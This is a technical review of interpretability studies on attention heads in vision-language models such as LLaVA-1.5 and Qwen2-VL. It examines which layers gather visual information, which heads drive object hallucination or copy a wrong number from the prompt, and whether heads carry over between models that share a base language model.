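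The supplement also shows attention maps of 19 different heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, all in layers 11 to 17, in six photographs. One is head 24 of layer 14, which has the same number as the top localization head of Kang and colleagues. Three others, (14, 29), (16, 4) and (17, 9), are among the ten heads that contributed most to naming the main object in the three example photographs of the image-to-text study. Random lists with the same number of heads in each layer as these two would share about 0.7 heads on average. The overlap of three is only suggestive, because Jiang and colleagues chose the maps as illustrations and the papers may not number heads in the same way.

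### The first five layers do almost as well

Jiang and colleagues compared four ranges of layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B in two ways. In the first test, a small neural network received the VAR of every head in a range and learned to tell hallucinated words from correct ones. In the second, they strengthened attention to the image in all the heads of a range while the model wrote captions. For each image token, they added a bonus to the head's raw attention score S, before the softmax step:

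new S = S + α · (average of |S| over the heads of the layer)

The bonus is large where many heads have large scores for the same patch. The strength α was 0.5.

| Layers | Number of layers | Detector (AUROC) | Captions with a hallucinated object | F1 of the captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 5 | 89.6% | 31.0% | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 14 | 90.2% | 25.0% | 76.1 |
| 19–26 | 8 | 87.3% | 53.4% | 77.5 |
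| 27–31 | 5 | 84.3% | 53.4% | 77.2 |
| All 32 (detector) or unmodified model (captions) | | 90.3% | 53.0% | 76.7 |

Layers 5 to 18 score highest in both tests, which Jiang and colleagues present as support for their account. But in the detection test they beat the first five layers by only 0.6 points, which is too little to mean much on a test set of about 1,250 words. The detector for layers 5 to 18 also used almost three times as many heads.

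The caption test gave a similar result. Changing 14 layers lowered the hallucination rate by 28 percentage points, while changing the first five lowered it by 22 and kept F1 slightly higher. The result also depends steeply on α. When layers 5 to 18 were changed, 41.6% of captions still had a hallucinated object with α at 0.4. With α at 0.6, only 1.0% did, but F1 fell to 49.3. Using the same α for 14 layers and for five therefore can't show which layers matter more. It would be fairer to compare the ranges at α values that give equal F1.

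The result for the later layers is clearer. Strengthening attention to the image in layers 19 to 31 barely changed the hallucination rate. Jiang and colleagues write that it increased hallucination, but the rise from 53.0% to 53.4% is a difference of two captions out of 500. This is what one would expect if the model finishes gathering visual information by about layer 18.

### Why a search can favour or exclude the early layers

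In LLaVA-type models, Bi and colleagues found that attention from the answer token to the image also peaked before the middle layers. It was high in the first layers, fell, rose again further on and declined towards the end, though it rose once more in a few heads at the output. They contrast this pattern with retrieval heads, which are spread more evenly over the layers.

Jiang and colleagues also saw high attention in layer 0 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, but not in Shikra or MiniGPT-4. All nine models Bi and colleagues studied belong to the LLaVA family, so the early peak may be a feature of that family.

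Attention in the first layer also can't do everything that attention in layer 14 can. Before the first attention step, no token has taken in information from any other, so a head's query depends only on the current token. In a chat prompt, the last token before the answer is usually the same whatever the question, so a first-layer head's query there can't depend on the object the user named. Consistent with this, Bi and colleagues observed broad attention over the whole image in the first layer and more concentrated attention later.

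Whether such heads end up on a list depends on the recipe. Kang and colleagues exclude the first two layers before they score anything, so their method could not have found a localization head there. Bi and colleagues do the opposite. Their score for a head multiplies its image attention α by a factor that depends on its concentration C and its layer number l:

score = α · (1 + C · f(l))

f(l) = k/(l + ε) + a·e^(−b·l)

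The function f is largest at layer 0 and shrinks with depth. Suppose k, a and ε are all 1 and b is 0.5 (invented values), and two heads each put 0.30 of their attention on the image with a concentration of 0.5. If the first head is in layer 0, f is 2 and the head scores 0.30 × 2 = 0.60. If the second is in layer 15, f is about 0.06 and the head scores 0.31. The second head would need an image attention of 0.58 to match the first. The gap grows quickly with a smaller ε, because f at layer 0 is k divided by ε alone.

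Bi and colleagues chose this form to make up for the low concentration of early heads, and because they consider deeper layers less relevant. That may be a sensible way to build a list, but the resulting list isn't evidence that visual heads cluster in early layers. Their attention heatmaps are better evidence for the early peak because they don't use the score.

### Removing heads at three depths

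This problem affects the masking test by Bi and colleagues less because they took the top 20 heads from each third of the layers. They compared the accuracy lost by masking these heads with the accuracy lost by masking 20 random heads from the same third. The table shows the drops in percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Heads removed | MMBench: top / random | POPE: top / random | QBench: top / random |
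|---|---|---|---|
| 20 early heads | 24.4 / 3.3 | 28.2 / 4.0 | 20.9 / 3.3 |
| 20 middle heads | 11.9 / 2.0 | 15.3 / 2.9 | 10.4 / 2.2 |
| 20 late heads | 6.6 / 1.0 | 7.2 / 1.0 | 5.1 / 1.5 |

On all three benchmarks, the early heads matter most and the late heads least. Bi and colleagues report that removing up to 100 late heads had little effect.

The exact figures are unreliable. The paper has a second masking table, which varies the number of early heads removed, and its accuracies before masking don't match those in the first. The first table's accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B (75.44, 85.27 and 63.37) appear in the second under LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, with two digits transposed in the last, so one table's column labels may be swapped. If they are, masking early, middle and late heads would lower LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score by about 30, 11 and 1 points, against 2, 2 and 1 for random heads. The order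 is the same under either reading, but late heads would hardly matter if the labels are swapped.

The second table also seems to contain copying errors. For LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, removing the top 20 early heads causes the same drops as removing 80 other early heads, 41.47 on POPE and 21.22 on QBench. Removing the top 10 also causes the same drops on those two benchmarks as removing 50 others.

Removing 30 or more early heads seems to damage language processing as well as image processing. A model that has lost all access to the image should still get about half of the POPE questions right by guessing. When Bi and colleagues removed the top 30 early heads, accuracy fell from 85.5% to about 30% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and to about 19% in the LLaVA-1.6 model. With 50 heads removed, it fell to about 16% and 10%, respectively. Scores this far below 50% suggest that the models had mostly stopped giving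 usable answers. Removing 20 heads may do some of the same damage, since accuracy stays slightly above chance in LLaVA-1.5-7B, at about 56%, but falls to about 44% in the LLaVA-1.6 model.

The random heads are also a weak control here. If Bi and colleagues ranked the early heads by the score above, most of the top 20 could come from the first layer or two, while 20 random heads from the early third are spread over about ten layers. Knocking out more than half of one layer's heads may do more harm than knocking out two heads in each of ten layers, whatever the heads attend to. A layer-matched control would settle this, and it is most needed in the early layers.

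### Reading, locating and choosing the word

Some of the claims in the first table conflict only if the heads all do the same job. In MiniGPT-4, for example, Jiang and colleagues place the gathering of visual information in layers 3 to 14, while Yang and colleagues find hallucination heads in the second half of the network, from about layer 16. These ranges don't overlap, but the first is based on where object words attend to the image, and the second on how removing a head changes the probability of a wrong word. Visual information could enter in the first half of the model, and heads in the second half could then override it in favor of words that the text makes likely. Yang and colleagues' finding that hallucination heads attend mostly to text fits this sequence, though nobody has tested the two stages together on this model.

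In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 20 heads with the highest contrastive scores and the 20 with the lowest are both mostly in the middle and deeper layers, so depth doesn't separate good heads from bad ones either. Switching off a block of deep layers to reduce hallucination would also remove many of the heads that support correct words.

Ablation may also bias the result towards later layers. If a researcher removes a head in layer 6, the 25 layers after it can make up for the loss, partly with information that other heads also carry. A head in layer 28 has only three layers after it, so removing it can have a larger measured effect on the next word even if the head contributes no more to the model's understanding of the picture. Yang and colleagues didn't test for this bias, and their contrastive score would reduce it only if later layers compensate equally for correct and hallucinated words.

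Causal tests suggest that the heads that matter most for naming the main object are in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the image-to-text study, the five largest contributors for each of the three example photographs were all in layers 14 to 20. These layers come after most of the enrichment stage, which began at layer 5, and overlap the start of semantic refinement. Heads that attend to the image earlier may prepare information that these heads pass on. The depth also varies with the task. In the four-task comparison by Wang, Hu and Jiang, retrieval relied more on early layers than captioning did.

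Schaumlöffel and colleagues separate two of these jobs on the same photographs. They asked the models either to list the objects in a picture or to give the coordinates of a box around one object. To make sure the models were using the object and not guessing from the scene, they painted it out of each photograph and kept only objects that a model recognised in the original but missed in the altered version. In all three models, 2,248 objects met this condition.

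They then used causal mediation analysis, a family of methods that includes ablation and patching, to measure how much individual heads contribute to each model's answer. A very small set of heads accounted for the effect in both tasks. Listing and locating shared some early processing, but their most important heads were largely different. Locating an object also depended on the heads that were critical for listing it, so the models seem to identify an object first and then work out its position. Studies of locating heads and naming heads could therefore correctly report different layers for the same model.

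The difference between the two families is harder to attribute to the task, because the photographs, tasks and method were the same. The heads were mostly in early to middle layers in the LLaVA-1.5 models and in middle to late layers in InternVL-3.5-8B. InternVL-3.5 has a different vision encoder and base language model, merges neighbouring image tokens and cuts large pictures into tiles, and any of these could be the cause. The difference is good evidence that the depth of these heads in LLaVA-1.5 is not a general property of vision-language models.

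### Hallucination signals at every depth

Wang and colleagues retrained the Role-Break detector on only part of each network, which provides another check. The figures are AUROC values averaged over six models.

| Layers used | POPE (yes/no) | AMBER (yes/no) | M-HalDetect (descriptions) | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.5 | 97.4 | 84.4 | 94.6 |
| First half | 95.6 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 93.9 |
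| Middle half | 96.2 | 97.1 | 83.6 | 93.5 |
| First quarter | 79.1 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 91.9 |
| Last quarter | 95.5 | 95.7 | 80.7 | 90.2 |

Wang and colleagues say that any half of the network recovers most of the signal. They tested only the first and middle halves, but the claim probably holds for the second half too, since the last quarter alone does nearly as well on the yes/no questions. The middle half scores best on three of the four benchmarks, but it beats the first half by less than a point. The last quarter reaches 95.5 on POPE, so the signs of hallucination are not confined to the middle layers. In a 32-layer model, the last quarter is layers 24 to 31, well after the stage that Jiang and colleagues consider most informative.

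The first quarter of the layers loses 17 points on POPE but less than 3 on COCO captions, where it beats the last quarter. This may be because the share of attention that early layers give to the model's own words can indicate how long the caption already is. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in captions, so knowing the length would help with captions but not with one-word answers. The same signal could explain part of the good result that Jiang and colleagues got from layers 0 to 4.

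On its own, Jiang and colleagues' detector for layers 5 to 18 would have looked like strong evidence for the middle layers, but detectors built on the layers before and after them work nearly as well. Good detection from one block of layers is therefore weak evidence that the heads causing hallucination are in that block. These results also don't show that heads at every depth cause hallucination, because a detector only needs a signal that goes along with it. In the same study, Wang and colleagues found that the band of layers where image attention best separated hallucinated from correct words differed between the two models, even when depth was measured relative to the number of layers in each.

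## Do models built on the same language model share their heads?

Head numbers can only carry over between models that started from the same weights, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary when a language model is trained from scratch. Developers often attach different vision encoders and projectors to the same base language model, or train it on different images. Comparing the resulting models shows how much these visual differences can change the heads when the language model starts from the same weights.

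### Which models count as one family?

Bi and colleagues compared the heads of their nine LLaVA-type models. They combined each head's image attention with its concentration, using the general counting questions with a box drawn on the picture, and calculated the Pearson correlation between models. They report correlations above 0.8 within a family and below 0.1 between families, and conclude that models of the same type typically share the same visual heads.

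The family result covers fewer models than it seems to.

| Base language model | Vision-language models in the study | Pairs with the same number of layers and heads |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5, 7B | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, ViP-LLaVA | 3 |
| Vicuna v1.5, 13B | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, ViP-LLaVA | 3 |
| Mistral, 7B | LLaVA-1.6 | none |
| Llama 3, 8B | ViP-LLaVA | none |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | ViP-LLaVA | none |

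A head-by-head correlation needs two models with the same number of layers and the same number of heads per layer. The 7B Vicuna models have 32 layers of 32 heads and the 13B ones have 40 layers of 40 heads, so at most six pairs can support the figure of 0.8, and all six use Vicuna. The other three base models appear only once each. Bi and colleagues don't explain how they compared models with different numbers of layers or heads.

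The six pairs also differ only moderately on the visual side. ViP-LLaVA builds on LLaVA-1.5 and passes features from several layers of the CLIP vision encoder to the language model. LLaVA-1.6 raises the number of image tokens from 576 to as many as 2,304, and its developers trained the vision encoder along with the rest of the model, while the encoder stays frozen in the other two. All three use CLIP, so these pairs differ in resolution, features and training, but not in the choice of vision encoder.

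Almost all heads of the 7B model put more attention on the image in LLaVA-1.6 than in LLaVA-1.5, which Bi and colleagues attribute partly to the larger number of image tokens. A general rise like this does not affect a Pearson correlation and can leave the ranking of the heads unchanged, but it may make a fixed cut-off unsuitable. The threshold of 0.24 that Kang and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5-7B would probably let through many more heads in LLaVA-1.6.

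Two models whose head scores have a correlation of 0.8 can also differ a lot in their top-ranked heads. If the scores followed a bell curve, two models with 1,024 heads each and a correlation of exactly 0.8 would share only about eight of their top 20 heads, though that is about 20 times as many as chance would produce. Bi and colleagues don't report top-k overlap.

The correlation thresholds of 0.8 and 0.1 are safer as a rough description than as exact measurements. Bi and colleagues describe the correlations as being between "retrieval score distributions", but they measured attention to images and didn't compute retrieval scores. Their sentence closely matches one in an earlier study of text-only models, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which has the same two thresholds. The pattern probably holds, since Bi and colleagues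 do show a correlation matrix for their own models.

### Why a correlation near zero doesn't mean different jobs

Wu and colleagues' results best illustrate what a low correlation between families means. They hid a sentence in a long text, asked a model to repeat it, and scored each head by how often it attended most to the word the model was copying. They compared base models with versions that developers had trained further on longer texts, tuned for chat, or turned into a mixture of experts (which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks).

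The derived models used the same retrieval heads as their base models, with correlations above 0.8, while models from different families had correlations below 0.1. Yet every model had retrieval heads, and they made up a similar share of all heads. Masking about 50 of them brought every model's score on the copying test below 50%, while masking random other heads lowered scores much less. The families therefore had heads with the same function at different positions.

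A Mistral-based model and a Vicuna-based model could contain the same kinds of image-reading heads and still have a correlation near zero.

The low figure does carry some information about depth. Suppose that two models have the same average score in each layer, but their heads are in unrelated orders within the layers. The expected correlation between them is then

r = (variance between layer averages) / (total variance of head scores)

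If differences between layers accounted for 30% of the variance, the correlation would be about 0.3 even if head numbers did not correspond between models. A correlation below 0.1 suggests that differences between layers account for little of the variance, or that the important layers differ between families. This is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that visual heads gather in the same layers in every model. Bi and colleagues themselves say that the location of visual heads varies between models.

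The low correlation between families also makes the correlation of 0.8 among Vicuna-based models more convincing. If a similar layer pattern were enough to produce it, the correlation between families should have been higher too, so the agreement among Vicuna-based models probably comes from individual heads.

### Finding heads that copy a wrong number from the prompt

A harder test is to replace the vision encoder and examine how heads affect the answer rather than where they attend. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) allows this comparison because two of its three models use Qwen2 as their base language model.

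| Model | Base language model | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2 | SigLIP |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2 | DFN-ViT |
| Janus-Pro-7B | DeepSeek-LLM | SigLIP-Large |

The researchers studied cases in which the user's text misleads the model about a picture. They asked a model to count the objects in photographs from CountBench, a set of 491 pictures with a known number of objects, and kept only the photographs it counted correctly. Then they asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the picture showed, for example four waterlilies in a picture of three. A model that described four waterlilies had copied the wrong number from the prompt, although it could count the flowers when asked directly.

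With two to four objects, the models usually corrected the wrong number in the prompt. With more than four, they repeated it increasingly often, approaching 80% to 90% of answers.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers removed one head at a time by replacing its output at every token with its average output over all tokens of the same input. This keeps the head's average contribution but erases differences between tokens, such as between the word "four" and its neighbours. A head's score is the share of responses that switch from the prompted number to the true one when the head is removed. These heads fit the general idea of hallucination heads, but the researchers selected them using a different kind of error from the one Yang and colleagues studied, which was invented objects in captions.

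The table lists the ten highest-scoring heads in each model, with the percentage of responses corrected. Layer numbers start at zero.

| Rank | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0H3 (49.0) | L0H3 (38.9) | L0H20 (31.2) |
| 2 | L0H6 (37.9) | L0H6 (26.9) | L1H7 (28.0) |
| 3 | L0H26 (30.2) | L11H15 (16.7) | L14H27 (17.7) |
| 4 | L11H15 (27.9) | L0H11 (8.1) | L12H9 (17.5) |
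| 5 | L0H23 (27.5) | L15H8 (7.6) | L11H18 (15.6) |
| 6 | L0H24 (21.5) | L14H13 (7.1) | L13H2 (14.0) |
| 7 | L0H15 (20.8) | L0H10 (6.8) | L0H24 (13.4) |
| 8 | L14H9 (17.8) | L7H3 (6.5) | L14H28 (13.2) |
| 9 | L0H11 (16.8) | L0H24 (6.0) | L8H11 (12.9) |
| 10 | L17H22 (15.1) | L8H13 (5.5) | L8H3 (12.6) |

The two models built on Qwen2 share five heads: L0H3, L0H6, L0H11, L0H24 and L11H15. Their two strongest heads are the same and in the same order.

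### Is five out of ten more than chance?

The 7B version of Qwen2 has 28 layers with 28 heads each, or 784 heads. Two random lists of ten would share 10 × 10/784 = 0.13 heads on average, far fewer than the overlap of five. However, seven of the ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the ten in Qwen2-VL are in layer 0, and a fair comparison has to account for this.

Random lists of seven and five heads from the 28 in layer 0 would share 7 × 5/28 = 1.25 heads on average. The real lists share four. The chance of sharing at least four is

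(35 × 21 + 21) / 98,280 ≈ 0.008

There are 98,280 ways to choose five heads out of 28. Of these, 35 × 21 include exactly four of the seven heads on the other list, and another 21 include five.

The other layers add a little to the evidence. Each list has one head in layer 11 and one in layer 14, and the lists share the layer 11 head but not the layer 14 one. Random lists with the same number of heads in each layer would share 1.3 heads on average over the whole model, and would share five or more less than once in 1,000 tries. The order of the heads is further evidence, since two random rankings of the heads in layer 0 would agree on first and second place only once in 756 cases.

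The evidence is strongest for the top few heads. The percentages for Qwen2-VL all fit a sample of 383 responses, which would mean that L0H24, in ninth place, corrected 23 responses and L8H13, in tenth, corrected 21. With a few different photographs, either could have dropped off the list, so the overlap could easily have been four or six. L0H3 corrected about 149 responses, far more than any other head except L0H6, so it is much more likely to stay on the list.

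Janus-Pro shares one head number, L0H24, with each of the other two models. Its base model has 32 heads per layer, and given how the heads are spread over layers, chance would produce about 0.5 shared numbers in each comparison. The match is therefore probably a coincidence. Janus-Pro and LLaVA-OneVision both use a SigLIP encoder, but their lists still have only that one head number in common. However, comparing head numbers couldn't reveal a common type of head between unrelated language models. In all three models, the strongest head is in the first layer.

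### The same head can behave differently

The head at L0H3 has a large effect in both Qwen2-based models, but its attention differs between them. In attention maps that the researchers averaged over all their samples, the LLaVA-OneVision head attends almost entirely to text, mostly to the current token and its neighbours. The Qwen2-VL head has a similar pattern over the text, but also has structured attention among the image tokens.

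In layer 0, a head computes its queries and keys directly from the vectors that enter the language model. The image tokens' vectors come from the vision encoder and projector, so replacing these two parts can change where L0H3 attends even if visual training doesn't change the head's weights. Visual training could also have changed those weights, and the maps don't show which of the two causes is responsible. A selection method based on image attention might have classified L0H3 as a text head in one model and as a partly visual head in the other.

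The heads also differ across models in how much they matter. Removing L0H24 alone corrected 21.5% of responses in LLaVA-OneVision and 6.0% in Qwen2-VL. Removing the top three heads worked about equally well in both, but removing the top ten corrected 83% of responses in LLaVA-OneVision and only 3% in Qwen2-VL. The researchers suggest that the larger removal interfered with Qwen2-VL's ability to generate text. They therefore settled on removing ten heads from LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro and three from Qwen2-VL, after which each model mostly stopped repeating the wrong number. Qwen2-VL's lower-ranked heads evidently serve other functions that the model needs, and the top-ten overlap doesn't show this.

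The researchers conclude that the copying comes mainly from the language model rather than from vision-specific components. They cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning tends to strengthen or repurpose mechanisms a model already has. Their conclusion is the most plausible explanation, because text-only models constantly copy words and numbers from earlier in the text. But the overlap alone could also be explained if Qwen2 did not use these heads to copy numbers, and both rounds of visual training gave the same heads that role because they started from the same weights.

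Running Qwen2 without images would help to decide between these explanations. A researcher could give it a sentence stating that there are three waterlilies, ask it to describe the four waterlilies, and remove L0H3 and L0H6. If it stopped repeating the wrong number, the copying heads would predate the visual training. The study covers only the three vision-language models, so it doesn't include this comparison.

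### How much hallucination heads resemble the base model's

Yang and colleagues compared the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B with Vicuna-7B, the text-only model it came from. They gave both models the same question and caption, with a text placeholder in place of the picture for Vicuna. For each head, they measured the cosine similarity between the two models' maps of attention among the caption's words. A similarity of 1 means the maps are identical apart from their overall scale.

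The strongest hallucination head had a similarity of 0.84, and the head at the other end of the contrastive ranking had 0.63. Yang and colleagues found an even wider gap when they repeated the comparison for MiniGPT-4 and Llama-2-7B. However, these figures are for only one head of each kind per model.

*Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Vicuna-7B and finds a smaller gap in the same direction.

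| Vision-language model and base model | Heads in each group | Hallucination heads | Heads at the other end of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Vicuna-7B (Yang and colleagues) | 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| MiniGPT-4 and Llama-2-7B (Yang and colleagues) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Vicuna-7B (Sun and colleagues) | 20 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The work of Sun and colleagues is a replication with more heads and a slightly different selection rule, but on the same pair of models. They take the contrastive score of Yang and colleagues and divide it by the spread of the effects that removing the head has on single words:

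E = S / √(σ²_hallucinated + σ²_correct)

S is the contrastive score, and the σ² terms are the variances of the effect over the hallucinated and the correct words. Suppose two heads both have S = 0.01, but the square root is 0.02 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.1, because the first has a much more consistent effect. Yang and colleagues would rank them equally. The two groups of researchers could therefore have chosen partly different heads, and neither reports how many heads their lists share.

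E can be negative, and the heads with the lowest values are those whose removal harms correct words more than hallucinated ones. Heads that do nothing have a value near zero and would be in the middle of the ranking. Sun and colleagues call the bottom 20 heads "hallucination-insensitive" and describe them as having little effect, which doesn't fit the formula. Both studies therefore compare heads that favour wrong words with heads that favour correct ones.

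### Part of the gap may come from the measure

The similarity score is biased toward making image-reading heads look less inherited, because Vicuna was given no image and its heads could attend only to text. LLaVA's heads also attend to the image, by an amount that depends on the word the model is writing.

In an example with invented attention weights, visual training has left a head unchanged. When the head processes two words of a caption, it looks back at the same two earlier words.

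| | Attention at word A | Attention at word B |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20 |
| LLaVA | 0.06, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.20 |

At word A, 90% of the attention that the head gave to the text in Vicuna now goes to the image. The head still gives the first earlier word three times as much attention as the second. But flattening the two attention maps into lists and comparing them, as Sun and colleagues do, gives a cosine similarity of 0.77, whereas a head that gave the image no attention at either word would score 1.

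Hallucination heads attend less to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Sun and colleagues found that these heads put 5.1 times as much attention on text as on the image, compared with 2.4 times for the average head and 1.5 times for the lowest-ranked group. Some of the difference in similarity would therefore appear even if training had left both groups equally close to Vicuna. Rescaling each row of the attention map to sum to 1 before the comparison would remove this effect.

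The scores also need a baseline, the similarity between randomly paired heads. Most heads give some attention to neighbouring words or to the first token, so two unrelated heads can have fairly similar maps. Without the baseline, it's hard to judge whether a score of 0.69 means a head is still close to the original or only about as similar as an unrelated head. A more direct check would compare each LLaVA head with all 32 Vicuna heads in the same layer and count how often the head with the same number is the best match.

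### Hallucination heads changed slowly in training

Yang and colleagues have separate evidence from the training process. They repeated the visual instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the stage in which the whole language model learns from pictures paired with instructions and answers, and measured how far the attention maps moved from where they began. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for two sets of attention weights P and Q is

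JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. JS is 0 when P and Q are the same and grows as they move apart. Over 5,000 training steps, the maps of the top three hallucination heads changed noticeably more slowly than those of the three lowest-ranked heads. Yang and colleagues call the hallucination heads "lazy".

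Following a single model from the start of its training avoids some of the problems with comparing LLaVA and Vicuna, but the evidence covers only three heads of each kind. Heads that favour correct words may also have had more to learn, since they had to start using images, which Vicuna never received. A head that changes slowly may therefore have little to do with images, whether or not it causes hallucination.

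Head 4 of layer 31 in LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to text without influencing hallucination, yet it could easily be highly similar to Vicuna. Similarity to the base model is therefore a poor way to pick hallucination heads, even if the heads chosen as such tend to be similar to it.

### What inheritance from the language model explains

Inheritance does explain why these heads rely on text. A language model learns which words usually follow others, and a head that helps with this will raise the probability of "chair" after "dining table". That is useful in ordinary writing, but in a caption it causes a hallucination if the picture has no chair and nothing else counteracts the head. Inheritance also explains why the same prompt-copying heads appear in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, whose vision encoders have little in common.

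Inheritance doesn't explain why some heads from the base model cause errors and others don't. The base model supplies hundreds of text-focused heads, and only a few have high contrastive scores. Whether a head causes errors probably also depends on what visual training adds around it, including how strongly other heads bring in evidence from the image. So two models with the same base could keep the same text-focused heads but have different hallucination heads.

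A direct test would compare the contrastive rankings of two vision-language models with the same or closely related base models. LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 would be suitable, because LLaVA's base model, Vicuna v1.5, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, the base model of the MiniGPT-4 that Yang and colleagues tested. Their visual inputs also differ a lot, since LLaVA-1.5 gives its language model 576 image tokens and MiniGPT-4 gives it 32. Yang and colleagues show maps of the contrastive scores for both models but don't report how many heads the two lists share. For caption hallucinations, then, the evidence shows that individual heads keep attention patterns from their base models, but it is still unknown whether models with a common base have the same hallucination heads.

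### Where do image-reading heads come from?

Vicuna was trained only on text, so a model built on it can inherit hallucination heads that process text in a certain way, but not heads that already read images. If the Vicuna-based models in Bi and colleagues' study share their image-reading heads, something about Vicuna's weights must have determined which heads would learn to read images.

Those heads may already have had a related function. For example, a head that finds the earlier word a phrase refers to could learn to find the matching patch of an image. There is some evidence for this in Qwen2-VL-7B, where the strongest retrieval heads, which copy words from ordinary text, also tended to read text from images. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads were already present in base models, so part of this reading ability may come from applying existing text retrieval to image tokens.

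Another possibility is that the heads had no relevant function at first, but their starting weights happened to match the vectors from the projector. Training would then strengthen that match. Models with the same base and similar vision encoders would end up with the same image-reading heads, while a very different encoder could lead to different ones. Comparing the Vicuna-based models can't rule this out because they all use CLIP. ViP-LLaVA also builds on LLaVA-1.5, so the two may agree partly because they share some visual training.

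Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, compared a language model's features before and after training on images. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents some property of the input. They found features that respond more to images than to text, some that emerged during training and others that already existed but changed direction. They traced the activation of these features to a small group of attention heads. This suggests a mix of new and repurposed mechanisms, at least for the spatial features in their case study.

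Even the set of heads that copy text may change during training. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) finds that, of the 5% of heads with the highest text-retrieval scores in Gemma3-12B after vision-language training, some were already in the top 5% in the pretrained version and others were not. Because the comparison model is pretrained and the final one is instruction-tuned, training on text instructions may have brought in some of the new heads. Still, a list made on the text-only or pretrained model may be incomplete for the finished one.

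The usual way of training these models makes it possible to test where the image-reading heads come from. As Bi and colleagues describe it, developers first train only the projector, keeping the vision encoder and language model frozen, and then fine-tune the language model as well. After the first stage, the model can process images, but the language model's attention heads still have their original weights, so any head that picks out the named object does so with inherited weights. A researcher could score all the heads after each stage, then repeat the training and scoring with a different vision encoder. Heads that ranked highly after the first stage with both encoders would be the best candidates for image-reading heads that the base language model already had in some form.

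## What carries over to a larger model or a different language model?

Models built on the same text-only model can share individual heads, as LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL do. A larger model does not share them, even when it has the same product name. The two LLaVA-1.5 models are built on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, which originate in separate training runs that started from random weights, so L14H24 in one does not correspond to L14H24 in the other. Researchers can still ask whether the same kind of head appears in both, at what normalised depth, and how it affects the answers.

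### Localization heads in ten models

Kang and colleagues looked for localization heads in ten models from seven families, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. In all ten, the rank correlation between how often the method selected a head and how much that head overlapped with the object was above 0.7, though they calculated it only over heads selected at least 1% of the time. The table shows how often the top three heads put the box in the right place on the RefCOCO validation set, and how the score for outlining the object changed with the number of heads.

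| Model | Correct boxes, 3 heads (%) | Outline, 1 head | Outline, 3 heads | Outline, 4 heads | Outline, 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 73.2 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 51.2 |
| Mini-Gemini-2B | 74.0 | 58.0 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 54.2 |
| InternVL-6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 61.0 | 55.7 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 85.1 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 85.3 | 70.1 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 65.3 |
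| ShareGPT4V-7B | 86.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 60.8 |
| LLaVA-7B | 80.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 57.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.5 | 70.3 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA-13B | 82.8 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 57.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.2 | 71.7 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

The method always returns three heads, so finding three in a model proves little. The accuracy of the boxes is better evidence that the method carries over. Even with the weakest model, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, 73.2% of the boxes were correct, while the best earlier method in the comparison that needed no training on the task reached 65.0%.

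Three heads also gave the best outlines, or came within 0.1 points of the best, in every model. Three were enough for both LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 1,600, so the number needed doesn't seem to grow with the model. The drop of 4 to 13 points from four heads to five is strange, because one extra map should not undo four good ones in all ten models. The drop may come from how the method adds the maps together and cuts out a region, in which case the result of three heads depends on the method as much as on the models.

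Larger models did better in each of the three families that Kang and colleagues tested at two sizes. The gain was 12.1 points for DeepSeek-VL (1.3B to 7B), but 2.5 for LLaVA and 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 (both 7B to 13B). Moving from LLaVA-7B to LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 6.2 points by changing the architecture and training data at the same size. Above 7B, size seems to matter less than how the developers trained the model.

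Small models may also spread the information over more heads. Kang and colleagues compared their three heads with F-LMM, which trains a decoder to outline objects from the attention of all heads.

| Model | Outline score, top three heads | Outline score, decoder trained on all heads |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 56.3 | 75.0 |
| Mini-Gemini-2B | 59.8 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 73.9 | 76.1 |
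| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.2 | 75.2 |

The decoder does about equally well on every model, while the three heads fall far behind it on the two small ones. The small models may encode roughly where the object is but lack a few heads that mark it cleanly. However, the decoder was trained on outlined objects, so it may just be good at repairing poor maps.

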